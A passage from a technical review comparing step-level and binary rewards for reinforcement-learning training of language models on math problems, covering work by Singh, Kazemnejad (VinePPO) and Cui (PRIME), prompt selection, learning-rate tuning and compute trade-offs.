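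The collapse has two other possible explanations. First, the step scores were centered within each completion, so only the binary reward showed whether one completion was better than another. A weight of 5 on the step scores may have overwhelmed that reward. The cosine would not show this, because it leaves out the part of the update that weights whole completions. Second, the learning rate was ten times the one in the equal-compute studies. Singh and colleagues later found that this rate damaged every type of run over longer training, including those with only the binary reward. The high weight may have made an already fragile setup collapse.

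Trials on other models did not strengthen the case for the dense reward. In 43 runs on a 7-billion-parameter model, no dense-reward setting exceeded the binary reward's average gain. The only positive results came from pilot runs on Phi-4 with one seed each.

### Choosing prompts instead of scoring steps

Compute can also be used to choose which problems to train on. Before each update, Singh and colleagues drew 24 candidate prompts and predicted the model's success rate on each from the model's internal activations, without generating any text. They then trained on the six prompts with predicted success rates closest to 50%, plus two random ones.

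At equal tokens, this raised accuracy by an average of 1.7 points for Qwen3-0.6B (54 seeds) and 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B (60 seeds). At equal time, the gains were 1.0 and 0.5 points. Both models also improved on 1,543 other test problems. Choosing eight of the same candidates at random did not help, so the gain came from how the eight were selected. The other four models showed no significant gain with the same training problems.

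Having fewer uniform groups does not fully explain the gain. Selection raised the share of groups with both correct and incorrect answers by 8 to 19 points in every setting, but accuracy rose in only some of them. Discarding uniform groups after generating them, as DAPO does, lowered accuracy by 1.8 points at the same token budget because the discarded text used part of that budget.

Selection helped mainly when the model was likely to fail more than half of the candidates, so that selection shifted training toward easier prompts. Singh and colleagues formed this explanation after seeing their early results, then tested it with six preregistered predictions. Five held, but the predicted gain on Llama-3.2-1B was not significant. When they selected prompts with predicted success near 25%, the gain disappeared on both models that had benefited.

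Tuning the learning rate worked nearly as well as prompt selection. For Qwen3-0.6B, doubling the rate raised accuracy with the binary reward by 1.9 points, matching prompt selection. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a constant doubled rate lowered accuracy by about 3 points, but starting at the doubled rate and reducing it to zero brought accuracy within half a point of that from prompt selection. Longer training also reduced the benefit of prompt selection, which fell from 1.9 points to 0.5 in one study of Qwen3-0.6B when the token budget doubled.

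A gain of one or two points from a dense reward is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer has also tuned the learning rate for the run with the binary reward, because the dense reward might only be making up for slow early learning.

### Evidence that step-level rewards save time

Kazemnejad and colleagues found that Monte-Carlo rewards can save time even after counting the time needed to generate the continuations. Their method, VinePPO, replaces PPO's value network, which predicts success from each point in a completion, with estimates from nine continuations of every reasoning step. They tested it on models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters, after fine-tuning each on the training problems from MATH or GSM8K.

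The continuations made each round of training up to five times slower for the small model and up to twice as slow for the large one. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time and a ninth of the updates for the small model, and in about two-thirds of the time and 36% of the updates for the large one. Kazemnejad and colleagues tuned the settings for PPO and reused them for VinePPO, which makes the result stronger.

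Raising the number of continuations from one to three to nine also improved the small model's accuracy and reduced the time it needed, although each round took longer. Singh and colleagues, however, found that fewer continuations did better at equal time.

PPO's value network was a weak method to compare against. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled 256 continuations from each of several points to estimate success rates accurately. For most of training, the value network was hardly better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps.

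Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, avoid continuations altogether. Their method, PRIME, trains a second language model to tell correct completions from incorrect ones. The reward for each token is

β log(second model's probability / reference model's probability)

where β is a constant, 0.05 in their experiments. The second model starts as a copy of the reference model, so at first every token's reward is zero. As it learns from the outcomes, it raises the probability of text that tends to appear in correct completions, and those tokens earn a positive reward. It needs no step labels and keeps learning throughout the run.

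PRIME calculates the token-level and outcome advantages separately and adds them. The main version does not divide by the standard deviation, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes, so it does not enlarge tiny differences the way GRPO does.

Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and programming with each of four algorithms. The outcome reward was binary for mathematics and the share of test cases passed for programming. The table shows the average score on seven benchmarks after 240 steps.

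| Algorithm | Outcome reward only | With PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9% | 41.0% |
| GRPO | 36.1% | 37.8% |
| REINFORCE, which uses no baseline | 36.0% | 37.8% |
| PPO | 35.8% | 39.4% |

With RLOO, PRIME reached the outcome-only run's final training reward in 40% of the steps and ended with a 6.9% higher training reward. The reported 4.1-point gain in test accuracy may be too high. The seven scores listed for RLOO without PRIME average 38.1%, not the reported 36.9%, so if those scores are right, the gain is 2.9 points.

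The gains are less likely to be due to chance because they appeared with all four algorithms, but Cui and colleagues do not report how much results vary between repeated runs. The RLOO run with PRIME averaged 36.8% at step 80, 36.5% at step 160 and 41.0% at step 240, so the size of the gain depends heavily on when they measured it. More than half of the 1.7-point gain with GRPO comes from two extra correct answers on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME.

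Cui and colleagues found that the second model became worse at recognizing correct completions during training when they trained it in advance and then kept it fixed, but became better when they kept updating it. Updating the model could therefore make its reward harder to exploit than one from a fixed reward model.

### Why the results disagree

The studies disagree about Monte-Carlo rewards probably in part because they compared against different methods. Kazemnejad and colleagues measured time savings relative to PPO, which trains a value network that works poorly. Singh and colleagues compared against GRPO, which has no value network. VinePPO also reached higher accuracy than GRPO and RLOO, but that comparison gave each method 64 training completions per problem and did not count VinePPO's continuations.

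The training recipes differed in other ways too. Kazemnejad and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the task first, used a KL penalty and cut completions between reasoning steps. Singh and colleagues used neither the fine-tuning nor the penalty, and they cut at fixed token positions, so a segment could begin or end in the middle of an argument. Their VinePPO-style variant copied the step advantages and the repeated updates but not the rest of the recipe. At the end of its token budget, it was about even with the binary reward at the same training time. This result therefore does not show that the original method would fail against GRPO.

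The right comparison also depends on whether compute or training problems are scarce. A developer with plenty of problems can use extra compute to train on more of them. If there are only a few thousand suitable problems, it may be worth using that compute to extract more from each one. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that VinePPO was more accurate on the test problems than the other methods were at the same training accuracy.

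PRIME's results conflict less directly with those of Singh and colleagues. Cui and colleagues compared runs by training steps, which doesn't count the compute used to run and update a second model. That should take far less compute than generating continuations, so PRIME could still perform better at equal compute. Singh and colleagues did not test this. Their PRIME-like control used the model being trained in place of the separate reward model, and its update was unrelated to the direction that would improve accuracy. Their learned critic is closer to PRIME in compute, but it was a simple regression, not a full language model. Each PRIME update also used 1,024 completions, compared with 64 in Singh and colleagues' runs.

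### Longer completions and harder problems

Singh and colleagues obtained their equal-compute results with models of up to 4 billion parameters, completions of up to 768 tokens and mathematics problems with numerical answers. They tested dense rewards only on Qwen models and used the two Llama models only for prompt selection.

Longer reasoning could make step-level rewards either more or less useful at equal compute. If a developer keeps the number of cuts fixed, continuations take up the same share of the tokens at any length, but each segment covers more text. If the segments stay the same length, the number of continuation tokens grows with the square of the completion's length. A 16,000-token completion with a cut every 400 tokens has 39 cuts, and four continuations from each would take about 78 times as many tokens as the completion itself. But locating a mistake is also more useful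 in a long solution, because a binary reward penalizes many more correct steps along with the mistake.

The models could also solve some of the problems before training (about 22% of the test problems for Qwen2.5-1.5B), so the binary reward already provided a useful signal and extra updates were valuable. Extra updates would not have this value on problems that the model never solves.

Prakash and Buvanesh found with VinePPO that a Monte-Carlo reward also gives no signal on such problems. A reward that uses reference solutions, like ExpRL's, can still rank the failed attempts, but Singh and colleagues did not compare such a reward with the binary one at equal compute.
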